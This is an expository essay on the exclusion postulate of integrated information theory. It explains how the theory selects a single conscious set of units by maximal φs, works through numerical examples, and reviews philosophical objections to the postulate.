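# The exclusion postulate of integrated information theory as a rule for drawing boundaries

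## What is the exclusion postulate, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a mathematical theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004 and has since revised several times with colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. It uses a description of how the parts of a physical system act on one another to derive whether the system is conscious, how conscious it is, and what its experience is like. Consciousness here means having any experience at all, such as seeing a blue sky or dreaming of a friend's face.

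The exclusion postulate of IIT determines which parts of the world belong to a conscious being. IIT describes a system as a set of units, which are small interacting parts such as neurons or logic gates. Under the postulate, a set of units is conscious only if it has more integrated information than every other set that overlaps it. Integrated information is roughly what the set does as a whole beyond what its parts would do separately. Tononi and his colleagues conclude that a conscious being has a boundary in nature that doesn't depend on an observer.

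### One brain, many candidates

The cerebral cortex of an awake person is a huge, densely connected set of cells. Leaving out one neuron gives another such set, and so does adding the thalamus, which constantly exchanges signals with the cortex. The whole brain is also such a set, as is the brain together with the body. Because each unit can be in or out, the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of units. Twenty units already give more than a million possible sets, most of which overlap.

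Yet the person has one experience, with particular borders. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, the current statement of the theory, give the example of waking up and seeing a white wall, a bed and one's own body. The experience includes the whole scene in front of the eyes, not just the left half, and excludes the wall behind the head. Something about the brain ought to explain this. The number of neurons does not, because the cerebellum has several times more neurons than the cortex and does not contribute to consciousness. Connection alone does not explain it either, because the cerebellum is connected to the cortex, and the cortex to the rest of the body.

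Scale raises the same difficulty. One can describe a brain as neurons, molecules or whole regions, and follow it by the millisecond or by the second. Moon and Pae (2018), in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, a critical history of IIT from outside Tononi's group, point out that the theory's basic notions apply equally well at every level. They repeat an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel: those notions alone would allow someone to treat China as a single mechanism whose parts are Chinese people. If integration were enough for consciousness, there would be many conscious subjects in and around every head. IIT uses the exclusion postulate to reduce that number.

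### From experience to its physical basis

Tononi and his colleagues begin with experience, whereas most neuroscientists begin with the brain and look for the activity that accompanies reports of experience. They list the properties that they think every possible experience must have, which they call axioms, and then ask what a physical system would have to be like to account for them. They call the matching requirements on the physical system postulates. A system that can meet these requirements is a set of units in a given state, which IIT calls a substrate.

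| | Axiom: what every experience is like | Postulate: what its substrate must be like |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | There is an experience | Its units can be affected by something and can affect something |
| Intrinsicality | It exists for the one who has it | The units affect one another, within the set |
| Information | It is specific: the wall is a wall, and white | The set in its present state picks out a specific cause and a specific effect |
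| Integration | It is one: the left side does not come separately from the right | The set does this as a whole that does not reduce to separate parts |
| Exclusion | It is definite: this scene, no less and no more | It is this set of units, at one definite scale |
| Composition | It has structure: the body is on the bed, the bed in the room | Subsets of the units have causes and effects of their own, which overlap |

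The axioms and the postulates do not have the same standing. Albantakis and colleagues claim that the axioms are beyond doubt, and they test each one by trying to conceive of an exception. Someone who tries to imagine an experience without unity ends up imagining two experiences, each with its own unity. Space, time and a sense of self are not axioms, because an experience without them is conceivable. The postulates are assumptions about the physical world, which they defend as an inference to a good explanation. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014), which set out version 3.0 of the theory, also describes a postulate as "an unproven assumption".

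Moon and Pae see an unbridged gap between IIT's axioms and its postulates, and exclusion is a good place to look for it. If every experience has definite borders, it is natural to infer that its substrate does too. But it does not follow that the substrate is the set with the *most* integrated information, rather than, say, the largest set that has any. To reach that conclusion, IIT needs a further principle, which Albantakis and colleagues call the principle of maximal existence: "what exists is what exists the most". The exclusion postulate depends more on this principle than on the axiom.

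### Cause–effect power and integration

The postulates are easy to misread because IIT uses "physical" in a narrow sense. To exist physically is to have cause–effect power, which means being able both to be affected by something and to affect something. An earlier, weaker version of this idea appears in Plato's *Sophist*, where a speaker grants real existence to whatever can either act or be acted on.

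To find out about a system's cause–effect power, an investigator sets the system to each of its possible states, lets it run for one step, and records the next state, repeating this often enough to estimate probabilities. The results form the transition probability matrix, a table with a row for each starting state and a column for each next state. Suppose two units, A and B, can each be on or off, and each copies the other's last state. If both are on or both are off, they stay that way. If only A is on, then only B is on at the next step, and vice versa. These four transitions make up the whole table, which IIT treats as a complete description of the pair. What the units are made of matters only through its effect on the table. What the system usually does when left alone doesn't matter either, because the table covers states that the system may never visit.

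Integration depends on how these powers change when the system is cut. If random noise replaces the signal from A to B, the present state no longer determines what B will do next, so the pair does something that A and B do not do separately. Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, gives the contrasting case of a digital camera's sensor chip, which he treats as a million light detectors that do not interact. The chip as a whole can be in an astronomical number of states, but cutting it into separate detectors does not change its performance at all, so it has no integrated information.

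IIT judges a system by the cut that makes the least difference to it, after correcting for the size of the cut. This is the minimum partition. The system integrated information, written φs, is how much the system's power over itself drops when it is cut there. Influence in only one direction is not enough to raise φs. Oizumi and colleagues compare this to a company's executive board. An employee who transcribes the recording of a board meeting is affected by the board, but he is not an integral part of it if he cannot give feedback.

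None of this yet limits the number of conscious things. A set of units can have substantial φs while a smaller set inside it has more and a larger set around it also has some. Albantakis and colleagues simulated a network in which all six units form an integrated whole, but one group of four is slightly harder to break up. Under the earlier postulates alone, both the six and the four would qualify. Exclusion keeps the four and rules out the six. IIT calls the set that exclusion selects a complex, and the two remaining units form a second complex with a low φs. The researchers suspect that a human brain is similar. The whole brain is certainly integrated, but a subset of regions, mostly at the back of the cortex, may have a much higher value than any other set, and the person's experience would then be the experience of that subset.

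### When do several things make up one thing?

In *Material Beings* (1990), Peter van Inwagen called the general form of this puzzle the special composition question, which is about when several things make up one thing. Contact is a poor answer, since two people do not create a new object by shaking hands. Some philosophers hold that any collection of things makes up a further thing, and others that none does. Van Inwagen holds that several things make up one thing when their activity constitutes a life. On his view, the particles in a cat make up a cat, but the particles in a table make up nothing and are only arranged like a table.

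IIT implies the same general type of answer, a single condition that some collections meet and most do not. Several units make up one thing when they have more φs than any other set that shares a unit with them. *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (2026) specifies that the value must be strictly greater. Applied to everything, the rule would divide the world into non-overlapping complexes.

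Unlike van Inwagen's wholes, a complex does not have to be alive, and most worked examples in the IIT papers are small networks of simulated gates. Van Inwagen's condition also allows one whole to be part of another. If a living cell has a life of its own, the cell and the animal it belongs to can both exist. In IIT they could not both be complexes. A neuron that belongs to the main complex in someone's brain is a unit of that complex and has no experience of its own.

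It is somewhat unclear how much IIT denies about the sets that lose. Albantakis and colleagues write that such sets are "excluded from existence", but they also grant that the six-unit network behaves as a highly integrated whole from the outside, or "extrinsically", and could carry out complicated functions. On a charitable reading, IIT separates two ways of existing. A losing set still exists for anyone who wants to study it, but it does not exist *for itself*, which in IIT would be the same as having an experience.

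### Observer-independent and intrinsic

The claim that nature draws the boundary can mean two things, which the IIT literature conflates. The first is that the boundary is observer-independent, meaning that the system and the world fix it regardless of who describes them. The second is that being a conscious whole is an intrinsic property of the system. Philosophers usually call a property intrinsic if a thing shares it with every exact physical duplicate, whatever the duplicate's surroundings.

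An intrinsic property does not depend on observers, since observers are part of a thing's surroundings, but many observer-independent properties are not intrinsic. Being the tallest person in a room is one example. Anyone with a tape measure gets the same result, but the tallest person can stop being the tallest without changing at all, when somebody taller walks in.

Oizumi and colleagues call an experience an "intrinsic property" of a complex, explaining that it exists "without the need for an external observer". This explanation supports only the claim that the experience is observer-independent. Albantakis and colleagues likewise describe a complex as existing absolutely, as opposed to relative to an external observer. The intrinsicality postulate uses the word in a third way, where "intrinsic" cause–effect power is just the power that a set of units has over itself.

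The distinction matters here because a set of units is a complex only if it scores higher than every overlapping set, including sets that contain units from outside it. This appears to make being a complex a comparative property, like being the tallest person in a room. An exact duplicate of a complex, wired into different surroundings, might be part of a larger set with a higher score, and so not be a complex itself. Someone could therefore accept that there is one correct boundary for everybody and still deny that the boundary depends only on what lies inside it.

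### How the rule arose

IIT originally allowed complexes to overlap. In 2004 Tononi defined a complex as a set of elements that has some integrated information and is not part of a larger set with more. This definition rules out a small set if a larger set containing it has more integrated information, but it does not rule out a weakly integrated large set that contains a strongly integrated smaller one. Tononi noted that the same element can therefore belong to more than one complex, and that "complexes can overlap".

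One simulation in *An information integration theory of consciousness* contains one complex inside another. Sixteen elements, divided into two groups representing the brain's hemispheres, form a complex with 72 bits of integrated information. Another element, representing input from below the cortex, projects to all the others, and a larger complex that includes it has 10 bits. Tononi called the highest-scoring set the "main complex", but he still counted the larger set as a complex. He also wrote that complexes are the "subjects" of experience. Taken literally, this means the simulated brain had two subjects, one inside the other.

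In 2004, Tononi already applied the idea of a maximum to questions of scale. He argued that integrated information in a brain should peak at some grain in space and time, probably with groups of neurons as elements and steps of tens to hundreds of milliseconds. After a tenth of a millisecond, activity in one half of the brain has not yet affected the other, so integrated information is zero. He later applied the maximum to the choice of elements as well, and made it exclusive.

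Tononi's 2008 restatement of the theory kept the older kind of definition, which tests whether a larger and better integrated set contains the candidate. The theory had no explicit axioms then, and Tononi motivated its requirements with thought experiments such as the camera. Moon and Pae trace the exclusion axiom and postulate to Tononi (2012), in *The Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, and to the 2014 paper. They add that a new thought experiment in 2012 compared the internet with a conscious experience, and was meant to show that information must be *maximally* integrated. The ban on overlap thus entered the theory between 2008 and 2012, together with the axioms.

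Oizumi and colleagues stated unambiguously in 2014 that "complexes cannot overlap" and that an element can belong to only one complex at a time. In their example network, elements A, B and C form the major complex and D and E a minor one. All five elements together are also integrated, and no larger set is more so. The five would therefore have counted as a complex alongside the three under the 2004 definition, but they do not under the exclusion postulate.

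The appendix to IIT 4.0, which *PLOS Computational Biology* published in 2023, compares versions of the theory but doesn't date the ban on overlap. It does record a change in the measure used to select sets. In 2014, Oizumi and colleagues ranked sets by Φ, which also gave the amount of consciousness. Albantakis and colleagues instead select sets by φs, then calculate Φ, the "structured information", as a sum over the causal structure within the selected set. A set can therefore be selected for its high φs and still have very little consciousness.

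## How does the theory pick out one set of units?

In IIT 4.0, an analyst finds a complex by computing a score, φs, for every candidate system and comparing the scores. The inputs are the transition probability matrix of a collection of units, which the IIT papers call a universe, and the universe's current state. To compute φs, the analyst discounts everything outside the candidate, finds the cause and effect that the candidate's current state specifies, cuts the candidate at its weakest point, and measures how much the cut weakens the connection between that state and its cause and effect.

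For example, in a universe of three units, A and B copy each other, as in the pair described earlier, and C copies A. No unit takes input from C. All three units are on. There are seven candidates: each unit alone, the three pairs, and the trio.

### Discounting the background units

Only a set's power over itself counts toward its score, so when an analyst scores {A, B}, C is a background unit and its influence must not be included.

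To measure effects, the analyst holds the background units fixed in their present state, which is known, because the next state depends on the present one. Causes are harder to measure because they depend on the state of the background one step earlier, and a unit that is on now may have been off then. In the 2023 journal version, Albantakis and colleagues start by treating every earlier state as equally likely, update on the present state of the universe, and average over the background states that remain possible. They average separately for each unit in the candidate and then multiply the results, so that an outside signal reaching two units at once cannot make them look coordinated. This gives the candidate one probability table for effects and another for causes. The 2022 preprint used a single table for both, with the background fixed in its present state.

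Neither A nor B reads C, so for {A, B} both methods give the same table.

### What the present state singles out

Call the candidate's present state *s* and one of its possible next states *e*. The intrinsic information that *s* has about *e* is

$$ii_e(s,e) = p(e \mid s)\,\log_2\frac{p(e \mid s)}{p(e)}$$

Here p(e | s) is the probability that the candidate goes to *e* after someone sets it to *s*, and p(e) is the average of that probability over all the states it could have been set to, weighted equally. The logarithm, which IIT calls informativeness, measures how far *s* raises the probability of *e* above chance. A doubling counts as 1 and a quadrupling as 2. The factor in front, selectivity, shrinks the result if *s* could also lead to other states.

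The formula for a possible previous state *c* is similar:

$$ii_c(s,c) = p^{\leftarrow}(c \mid s)\,\log_2\frac{p(s \mid c)}{p(s)}$$

The logarithm now compares the probability of the present state after *c* with its average probability after all possible previous states. The factor in front is the probability that the previous state was *c*, given that the present state is *s*. It can be calculated from the cause table with Bayes' rule if all previous states are equally likely beforehand. The unit is the ibit, or intrinsic bit.

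The candidate's effect state is the *e* with the highest intrinsic information, and its cause state is the *c* with the highest. Both choices apply the principle of maximal existence to states instead of sets. The two states depend only on the tables and the present state, so they may differ from the actual previous and next states, which also depend on outside influences.

In {A, B}, both units are on, and they will certainly both be on at the next step. If all four starting states were equally likely, that outcome would have a probability of one in four, since only one of them leads to it. The effect information is therefore 1 × log₂ 4 = 2. The only possible previous state is also "both on", so the cause information is 2.

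Adding C already lowers the cause information to 1. Two previous states could have led to the trio's present state, one with C on and one with C off, so each has a backward probability of only a half. The trio's effect information is still 2, because C will always match B at the next step and contributes nothing new.

### Cutting the candidate

The next step is to partition the candidate set, because high intrinsic information does not make a set one thing. Two unrelated pairs of units side by side would also have it. A partition divides the candidate into at least two parts and, for each part, severs its inputs from the rest, its outputs to the rest, or both. As before, severing a connection means replacing its signal with noise, which gives every possible state of the sender equal weight.

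The loss has the same form as intrinsic information, except that the cut system takes the place of chance. For a partition θ, with *e\** and *c\** as the chosen effect and cause states,

$$\varphi_e(\theta) = p(e^* \mid s)\,\log_2\frac{p(e^* \mid s)}{p_\theta(e^* \mid s)} \qquad \varphi_c(\theta) = p^{\leftarrow}(c^* \mid s)\,\log_2\frac{p(s \mid c^*)}{p_\theta(s \mid c^*)}$$

Negative values count as zero. The loss for the whole candidate is the smaller of the two sides:

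$$\varphi_s(\theta) = \min\{\varphi_c(\theta),\ \varphi_e(\theta)\}$$

Albantakis and colleagues justify taking the smaller of the cause and effect values with a second principle, minimal existence: "nothing exists more than the least it exists". A set that has a strong effect on itself but hardly any cause within itself therefore gets the lower of its two scores.

The cuts need a direction because of units like C. If cuts could only sever connections both ways, separating C from A and B would break the link from A to C. That would lose 0.5 on the cause side, and the trio would appear somewhat integrated. Severing only C's outputs loses nothing, because no unit receives input from C. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2023), which first presented this version of φs in full, requires every part of a system both to affect the rest and to be affected by it.

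Which cut is the weakest place? Raw loss would be a poor guide, since a cut that severs more connections tends to cost more, and the cheapest cut would often just slice off one unit. Each loss is therefore divided by the largest loss that such a cut could ever cause. Marshall and colleagues prove that this maximum equals the number of possible connections severed. The reasoning is short. Noise on one two-state input leaves at least half of a unit's original probability of reaching its specified state, which costs at most one bit, and each further input costs at most one more. Summing over all the units gives

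$$N(\theta) = \sum_i |S_i|\,|X_i|$$

where |Sᵢ| is the number of units in part *i* and |Xᵢ| is the number of units whose signals to that part the cut removes. The minimum partition is the one with the lowest ratio φs(θ)/N(θ). The score of the candidate is then the raw loss at that partition, without the division. With this correction, two large clusters joined by a thin bridge come apart at the bridge.

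{A, B} has only three different cuts.

| Connection severed | Loss | Largest possible loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B to A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 1 |

All three partitions tie for the lowest ratio, so φs for {A, B} depends on which one is chosen. The published rule takes the tied partition with the largest raw loss, which gives a φs of 2. Choosing one of the one-way cuts would give 1. Albantakis and colleagues defend the rule by the principle of maximal existence, which is a slightly odd justification because the search is for the weakest link.

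The rule also makes the score fragile. Suppose B's copy of A fails once in a thousand steps. Severing the connection from A to B now has a slightly lower ratio than any other cut, so the tie is broken and φs drops from 2 to about 0.998. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, a study of what finite experiments can establish about a network's inner workings, found such jumps to be common. They occur because the rule uses one quantity to select the cut and reports another. In one of their four-unit networks, the value is 1.13 bits at a tie and falls to 0.33 when one unit becomes very slightly less reliable. Scanning 400 random networks, they found 849 such jumps, nearly all of which changed the value by at least a quarter. The four-unit network remained the selected system throughout, as {A, B} does here. But if an overlapping set scored 1.5, the one-in-a-thousand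 fault would change which set is selected.

### Comparing the candidates

The other six candidates all score zero.

| Candidate | φs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 2 | Each unit affects the other |
| {A, B, C} | 0 | Severing C's outputs changes nothing |
| {A, C} | 0 | A does not read C |
| {B, C} | 0 | Neither reads the other |
| {A}, {B}, {C} | 0 | No unit reads itself |

Single units need a separate argument because one unit has no parts to cut. Its score is its intrinsic information, the smaller of its cause and effect values. When A is considered alone, B is a background unit that is on, so A will be on next whether A is on or off now. A's present state does not raise the probability of anything, so the logarithm and the score are both zero. The same holds for B and C, which both take input from A.

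{A, B} is therefore the complex, and C is outside it, even though C follows A perfectly and an observer could infer A's last state from C's.

For a larger universe, Albantakis and colleagues describe a search that runs in rounds. Leaving aside ties between whole systems, round *k* finds

$$S^*_k = \operatorname*{argmax}_{S \subseteq U_k} \varphi_s(S), \qquad U_{k+1} = U_k \setminus S^*_k$$

The search selects the highest-scoring set among the available units as a complex, removes its units, and repeats with the rest. The removed units still act as background in later rounds. This procedure excludes any other set that lies inside a complex, contains one, or shares only some of its units. In the example, the first round removes A and B, leaving only C, which scores zero and so is not a complex. Each round compares every subset of the remaining units, so the computation grows very quickly with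 the size of the universe. The full theory also repeats the search at every grain.

The search in rounds can accept more sets than the definition of a complex as a set that outscores every set overlapping it. Suppose {P, Q} scores 3, {Q, R} scores 2, {R, S} scores 1, and all other sets score less. The first round picks {P, Q}, which eliminates {Q, R} because they share Q. {R, S} then has the highest score among the remaining sets and becomes a complex, although it overlaps {Q, R}, which scores higher. Albantakis and colleagues allow for this by calling the stricter condition "sufficient". *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* uses that condition as the definition. Both approaches pick the same highest-scoring set, but they can disagree about which other sets are complexes.

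### When several overlapping sets score above zero

In the copying example, integration does all the work, and exclusion has no rival sets to eliminate. The IIT 4.0 papers illustrate the harder case with three noisy units, one off and two on, written aBC with a small letter for the unit that is off. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, and the sum sets its probability of being on. In the 2022 preprint, Albantakis and colleagues report these scores:

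| Candidate | φs |
|---|---|
| a | 0.06 |
| aB | 0.17 |
| aBC | 0.13 |

All three sets are integrated to some degree and contain unit a, so exclusion selects only one of them, aB. Unlike the copier, unit C can belong to a set with a positive score, but adding it to aB lowers the score from 0.17 to 0.13.

The journal version gives unit a alone a value of 0.04 instead of 0.06. The other two values are unchanged, and the same set still has the highest. The difference probably comes from the new treatment of background units on the cause side, which matters most for a single unit with two others around it.

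### Why a larger set can score lower

Adding a unit has two opposing effects on intrinsic information, which Albantakis and colleagues call expansion and dilution. Expansion raises it, because a bigger set has more possible states and picking out one of them is a larger departure from chance. Dilution lowers it, because the set also has more ways to end up in other states, which spreads its power over several of them.

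Suppose a set's present state completely fixes the next state of three units, and by chance all eight combinations would be equally likely. The effect information is log₂ 8 = 3. Adding a fourth unit that the state also fixes raises it to 4. If the fourth unit instead enters the expected state only 60% of the time, the effect information is 0.6 × log₂(0.6 × 16), or about 1.96, well below the original 3. If the fourth unit behaves like a coin toss, the effect information is 1.5. The fourth unit must be predictable about 81% of the time to keep the effect information at 3 or more. This threshold is higher for larger sets, at about 92% for a set of ten fully determined units.

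Marshall and colleagues built nearly this case. Their four deterministic units had intrinsic information of 4 on both the cause and effect sides, and making one unit 60% reliable cut both figures to 1.95. When they instead kept all four deterministic but gave unit D the same input–output rule as unit A, two previous states led to the present one, and the cause side fell to 1.5 and the effect side to 3. They call this kind of redundancy "degeneracy", and it also halved the trio's cause information when C joined A and B.

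Weak links are the other reason. A set can have a great deal of intrinsic information and still not be selected because one cut through it destroys little of that information. Marshall and colleagues compared three networks of four noisy units, all off, with different connection strengths. The last column gives the share of intrinsic information that the least damaging cut destroys.

| Wiring | Minimum partition | φs | Share lost |
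|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric ring, strong one way round and slightly weaker the other | Through the middle, into two pairs | 0.34 | 48% |
| Two strong pairs, weakly linked | Between the pairs | 0.15 | 21% |
| Three units bound together, a fourth loosely attached | Between the three and the fourth | 0.06 | 10% |

Every unit in all three networks receives the same total input strength. The networks differ in whether their connections leave a fault line, a place where the parts interact weakly or in one direction only.

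### How the wiring decides what wins

The same researchers then ran the whole search on a universe of eight units. Units A to E formed a loop, with a strong connection from each to the next and weaker connections between the other pairs. Unit F received input mainly from itself. G and H received input mainly from each other but were much noisier than the other units. Weak connections linked the three groups.

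The search found three complexes: {F} with φs of 0.49, the loop {A, B, C, D, E} with 0.12, and {G, H} with 0.06. Many other sets had positive scores but were excluded in favor of one of these. F scored about four times as high as the five-unit loop because a single unit has no weak internal link where it could be divided, and because F's strong connection to itself gave it considerable power over its own next state.

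Marshall and colleagues built up the loop one unit at a time, from A to E. Intrinsic information rose at every step, but φs stayed low through the first four units. As long as the loop has a gap, some cut avoids all the strong connections. The fifth unit closes the gap, so every cut breaks a strong connection and φs jumps. Adding F, G or H creates a new weak point where the system can be cut, and φs falls again. The boundary is therefore at five units because of how they are connected, and two sets of the same size can have very different φs values.

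Which units form a complex depends on noise as well as wiring. In *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025) reanalyzed a six-unit network from the IIT 4.0 papers while varying a parameter, K, that makes the units more or less predictable. The full network is a complex when K is above about 0.775, but it breaks up into two-unit complexes when K is lower, even though the wiring is the same.

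*Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* describes larger and much more regular rings. Each unit takes input from itself and its next two clockwise neighbours, and turns on if an odd number of those three are on. The preprint gives a computer-checked proof that, for any ring of at least eight units whose size is not a multiple of three, the whole ring is a complex in every state. The ring's φs is above 4, and that of every smaller set of its units is below 4. Each unit has only three inputs however large the ring is, so in theory a complex can be of unlimited size without dense wiring.

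### Why φs decides and Φ measures

When candidate sets share units, the theory compares them by φs, which measures how hard each set is to break into independent pieces. Φ measures something else, so it plays no part in the choice.

Φ can be calculated only once the borders of the complex are known. An analyst takes every subset of the complex, finds its cause and effect within the complex, and keeps it if its causal power does not reduce to that of its parts. IIT calls these distinctions. Inside {A, B}, for instance, A by itself has B as both its cause and its effect. Relations are overlaps between the causes and effects of distinctions. Φ is the sum of the integrated information of all distinctions and relations. Only distinctions that agree with the cause and effect state of the whole complex count, so the analyst must also know the complex's chosen states before starting the sum.

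Φ and φs can differ greatly, as they do in the ring of odd-counting units. With twenty units, all on, the proven lower bound on Φ is over 26 million, but the comparison that made the ring a complex depended on whether φs was above or below 4.

One could object that a theory of how conscious things are should select the most conscious candidate. Defenders of IIT can reply, using its integration postulate, that if a set of units nearly falls into two, its structure is not the structure of any one thing, even if its Φ is very large.

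### A revision that penalizes certainty

The φs formula changed again after 2023. Mayner and colleagues add a requirement that a system leave itself some alternatives. Their example is a single unit that always stays in its present state. By setting it to on and to off, an experimenter can discover that it copies its own state. But left alone in the on state, it has only one possible future, so the researchers conclude that it cannot make a difference to itself.

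They measure the alternatives by what they call intrinsic differentiation. On the effect side this is −log₂ p(e\* | s), which is zero if the effect state is certain and grows as it becomes less likely. The cause side has a matching term. They rename the old intrinsic information "specification", and define the new intrinsic information, *ii*, as the smallest of specification and differentiation on the two sides. The score becomes

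$$\varphi_s = \min\{\varphi_c,\ \varphi_e,\ ii\}$$

with φc and φe taken at the minimum partition as before.

Under this definition the perfect copiers A and B have no differentiation, and their φs falls from 2 to 0, so no set in the three-unit universe is a complex. If each copy succeeds nine times in ten, the pair scores about 0.30, compared with 1.37 under the 2023 formula. The sets containing C and the single units still score zero, so {A, B} is again the complex, but only because its copying is imperfect. The odd-counting ring is also perfectly deterministic, so it scores higher than its parts under the 2023 definition but not under the new one.

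The revision reverses some earlier advice. In 2023 Marshall and colleagues listed high determinism as necessary for high φs, but complete determinism now rules a system out. The highest φs comes at an intermediate level of determinism. For a single unit that tends to stay in its present state, φs peaks at 0.427 when the unit stays about 74% of the time. The new requirement also fits a little awkwardly with the rest of the procedure, where the alternatives that give a state its informativeness are states that an experimenter could impose. Here they have to be available to the system as it is.

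The examples are too few to show how often this changes which set of units the theory picks. In the six-unit network, differentiation limits φs only when K is above about 2.8. At those values the six units are still a complex, but with a lower φs than before.

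## Why should there be only one winner?

In the three-unit network from the IIT 4.0 papers, the pair aB has a φs of 0.17 and the trio aBC has a φs of 0.13. Under the exclusion postulate, the pair is a conscious being and the trio has no experience, even though its φs is above zero.

The postulate makes three separate claims. The first, definiteness, is that the substrate of an experience is a particular set of units, with each unit either in or out. The second, no overlap, is that two conscious sets never share a unit. The third, the maximum, is that when integrated sets share units, the conscious one is the set with the highest φs. Someone could accept definiteness and deny the other two, so a full argument for exclusion has to support all three.

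### From a definite experience to a definite substrate

Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, a long overview of the theory, claim that no experience could be indefinite. Anyone who tries to imagine one with less or more in it ends up imagining a different experience, which contains exactly what it contains. Their argument about the substrate can be set out like this:

1. Every experience is definite. It contains what it contains, neither less nor more.
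2. The cause–effect power of an experience's substrate must have every property that is essential to experience.
3. So the substrate of an experience is a definite set of units, neither fewer nor more.

Even if both premises are true, the argument supports only definiteness. Every sports club has a definite list of members, yet one person can belong to two clubs. Similarly, aB and aBC could each have its own definite experience. Neither would experience anything blurred or doubled, because the other's experience would not be part of its own.

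In 2014, Oizumi and colleagues worded the axiom more strongly, writing that at any given time there is only one experience with its full content, "rather than a superposition of multiple partial experiences". Introspection may show that a person's own experience isn't a superposition, but it can't show that no other experience depends on some of the same neurons. The newer wording is harder to doubt but has less bearing on overlap.

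The philosopher Tim Bayne argues in *On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory of consciousness* (2018) that the exclusion axiom has a problem of its own, apart from any difficulty in deriving a postulate from it. He distinguishes two readings. On the weaker reading, some contents are definitely in an experience and others are definitely not. Every theory of consciousness agrees with that, so it does not favor IIT. On the stronger reading, no content is ever vague. That would constrain theories of consciousness, but it isn't self-evident. Someone who sees a tiger probably does not see it as having exactly 78 stripes, and philosophers such as Michael Tye and David Papineau hold that consciousness itself can be vague.

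Bayne makes a similar point about time. According to IIT, an experience has a definite duration, but that duration ranges from a few tens to a few hundred milliseconds. If it varies, it is unclear what the axiom requires of a theory. Introspection is also a poor way to measure duration, and Bayne doubts that people have direct access to how long their experiences last, as opposed to the order of events.

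A defender can answer the tiger example by saying that the vagueness is part of the content, so the experience is definitely of a tiger with an unspecified number of stripes. This fits Tononi and Boly's test, in which any experience someone imagines is exactly that experience. But the answer saves the axiom by making it true of everything. Bayne makes a similar objection to the axiom of information, pointing out that every toaster is also the particular way it is.

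The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch defended IIT's axioms in The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Bayne*. Bayne had counted disagreement among theorists as evidence that an axiom isn't self-evident. Mørch replies that the axioms only have to be evident on introspection, and that Tye and Papineau reject definiteness for reasons other than introspection, such as their physicalism. She suggests that experiments supporting a postulate could also support its axiom. She grants that her reply doesn't answer Bayne's other charge, that many of the axioms are either trivial or implausible. That charge is the more serious one for exclusion. Tononi and Koch, two of IIT's authors, wrote in *Consciousness* (2015) that it "remains open" whether the axioms are valid, complete and independent.

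### The step from axiom to postulate

Bayne also asks what kind of inference leads from an axiom to its postulate. Words like "derived" and "translates" in the IIT papers suggest a deduction, but it could instead be an inference to the best explanation, as when someone sees wet streets and concludes that it rained. Albantakis and colleagues have since said that they mean an inference to a good explanation. This answers Bayne's question but not his further objection that such an inference has to be better than rival explanations. In 2018 he found no attempt in the IIT literature to consider other explanations of the axioms. The exclusion axiom has several. For instance, if all sets above some score were conscious, every experience would still have a definite substrate.

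Moon (2019), in *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia*, tries to supply the missing justification for the exclusion postulate. He finds the steps to the information and integration postulates natural, since it is hard to see how something uninformative could contribute to an informative experience. He sees no such link for exclusion, because a mechanism could produce several pieces of integrated information without excluding any, while the experience remained single and definite.

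Moon's own argument from the exclusion axiom to the postulate concerns mechanisms, the subsets of units inside a conscious system. Suppose that one mechanism specifies two irreducible pairs of causes and effects. If both pairs contribute to a single experience, they contribute in different ways, so a person might see red and blue at the same place. If they contribute to two experiences, those experiences share a physical basis, and Moon expects them to overlap, much as people with synesthesia hear colors. Either outcome would violate the axiom, so each mechanism must specify only one pair.

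The second half of the dilemma is the one that matters for whole systems, and it is the weaker half. Moon assumes that two experiences that share a physical basis must have mixed contents. But a brick can be part of both a wall and a house without blurring the border of either. If a neuron contributed to two subjects, each could still have a sharp visual field. To rule that out, Moon would have to assume that no unit can contribute to two subjects, which is close to what he set out to prove.

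### What exists the most

IIT's authors do not claim that introspection reveals which set of units is conscious. For that, Tononi and Boly turn to the principle of maximal existence, which they use whenever their definition of existence leaves several possibilities open. For whole systems, the argument is:

1. To exist physically is to have cause–effect power.
2. φs measures how far a set of units exists as one thing.
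3. When several sets compete for existence over the same units, the one that exists is the one that exists the most.
4. So, of any sets that compete for the same units, only the one with the highest φs exists.

This would justify both choosing the maximum and ruling out overlap. But saying that the sets "compete" already assumes that at most one of them can exist. Without that assumption, the scores show only that aB exists as one thing to a higher degree than aBC does. People differ in height, but it doesn't follow that only the tallest person has a height. If existence comes in degrees, a set that scores 0.13 would seem to exist to a small degree.

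Tononi and Boly soften this by granting that losing sets can exist for an observer, though not for themselves. They call these sets extrinsic entities and give the human body, the heart and the liver as examples. They call the line between extrinsic entities and complexes the "great divide of being". On this view, the principle determines which things have a point of view, but someone who accepts the distinction can still ask why only the highest-scoring set should have one.

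Even if this objection holds, the principle has the advantage that it also selects a system's cause and effect states and the scale of its units. One assumption that settles all these choices is better than a separate rule for each. The related principle of minimal existence has its own rationale, since a chain can't hold more than its weakest link can. It is harder to find a comparable rationale for excluding every candidate except the one with the highest value.

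It is also unclear what "the most" refers to. Tononi and Boly describe the quantity of consciousness, which Φ measures, as "the degree of intrinsic existence". Taken literally, this means the set that exists the most is the one with the highest Φ, yet the theory selects the set with the highest φs. The defense that a set must first hold together as one thing justifies requiring some φs, but not ranking the candidates that have it by how much they have.

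The argument also assumes, as Tononi and Boly explicitly state, that the physical world consists of finitely many units and that these units have a smallest size. Otherwise, scores might keep rising with larger sets or finer descriptions and never reach a maximum, in which case the principle would select nothing.

### Parsimony and double counting

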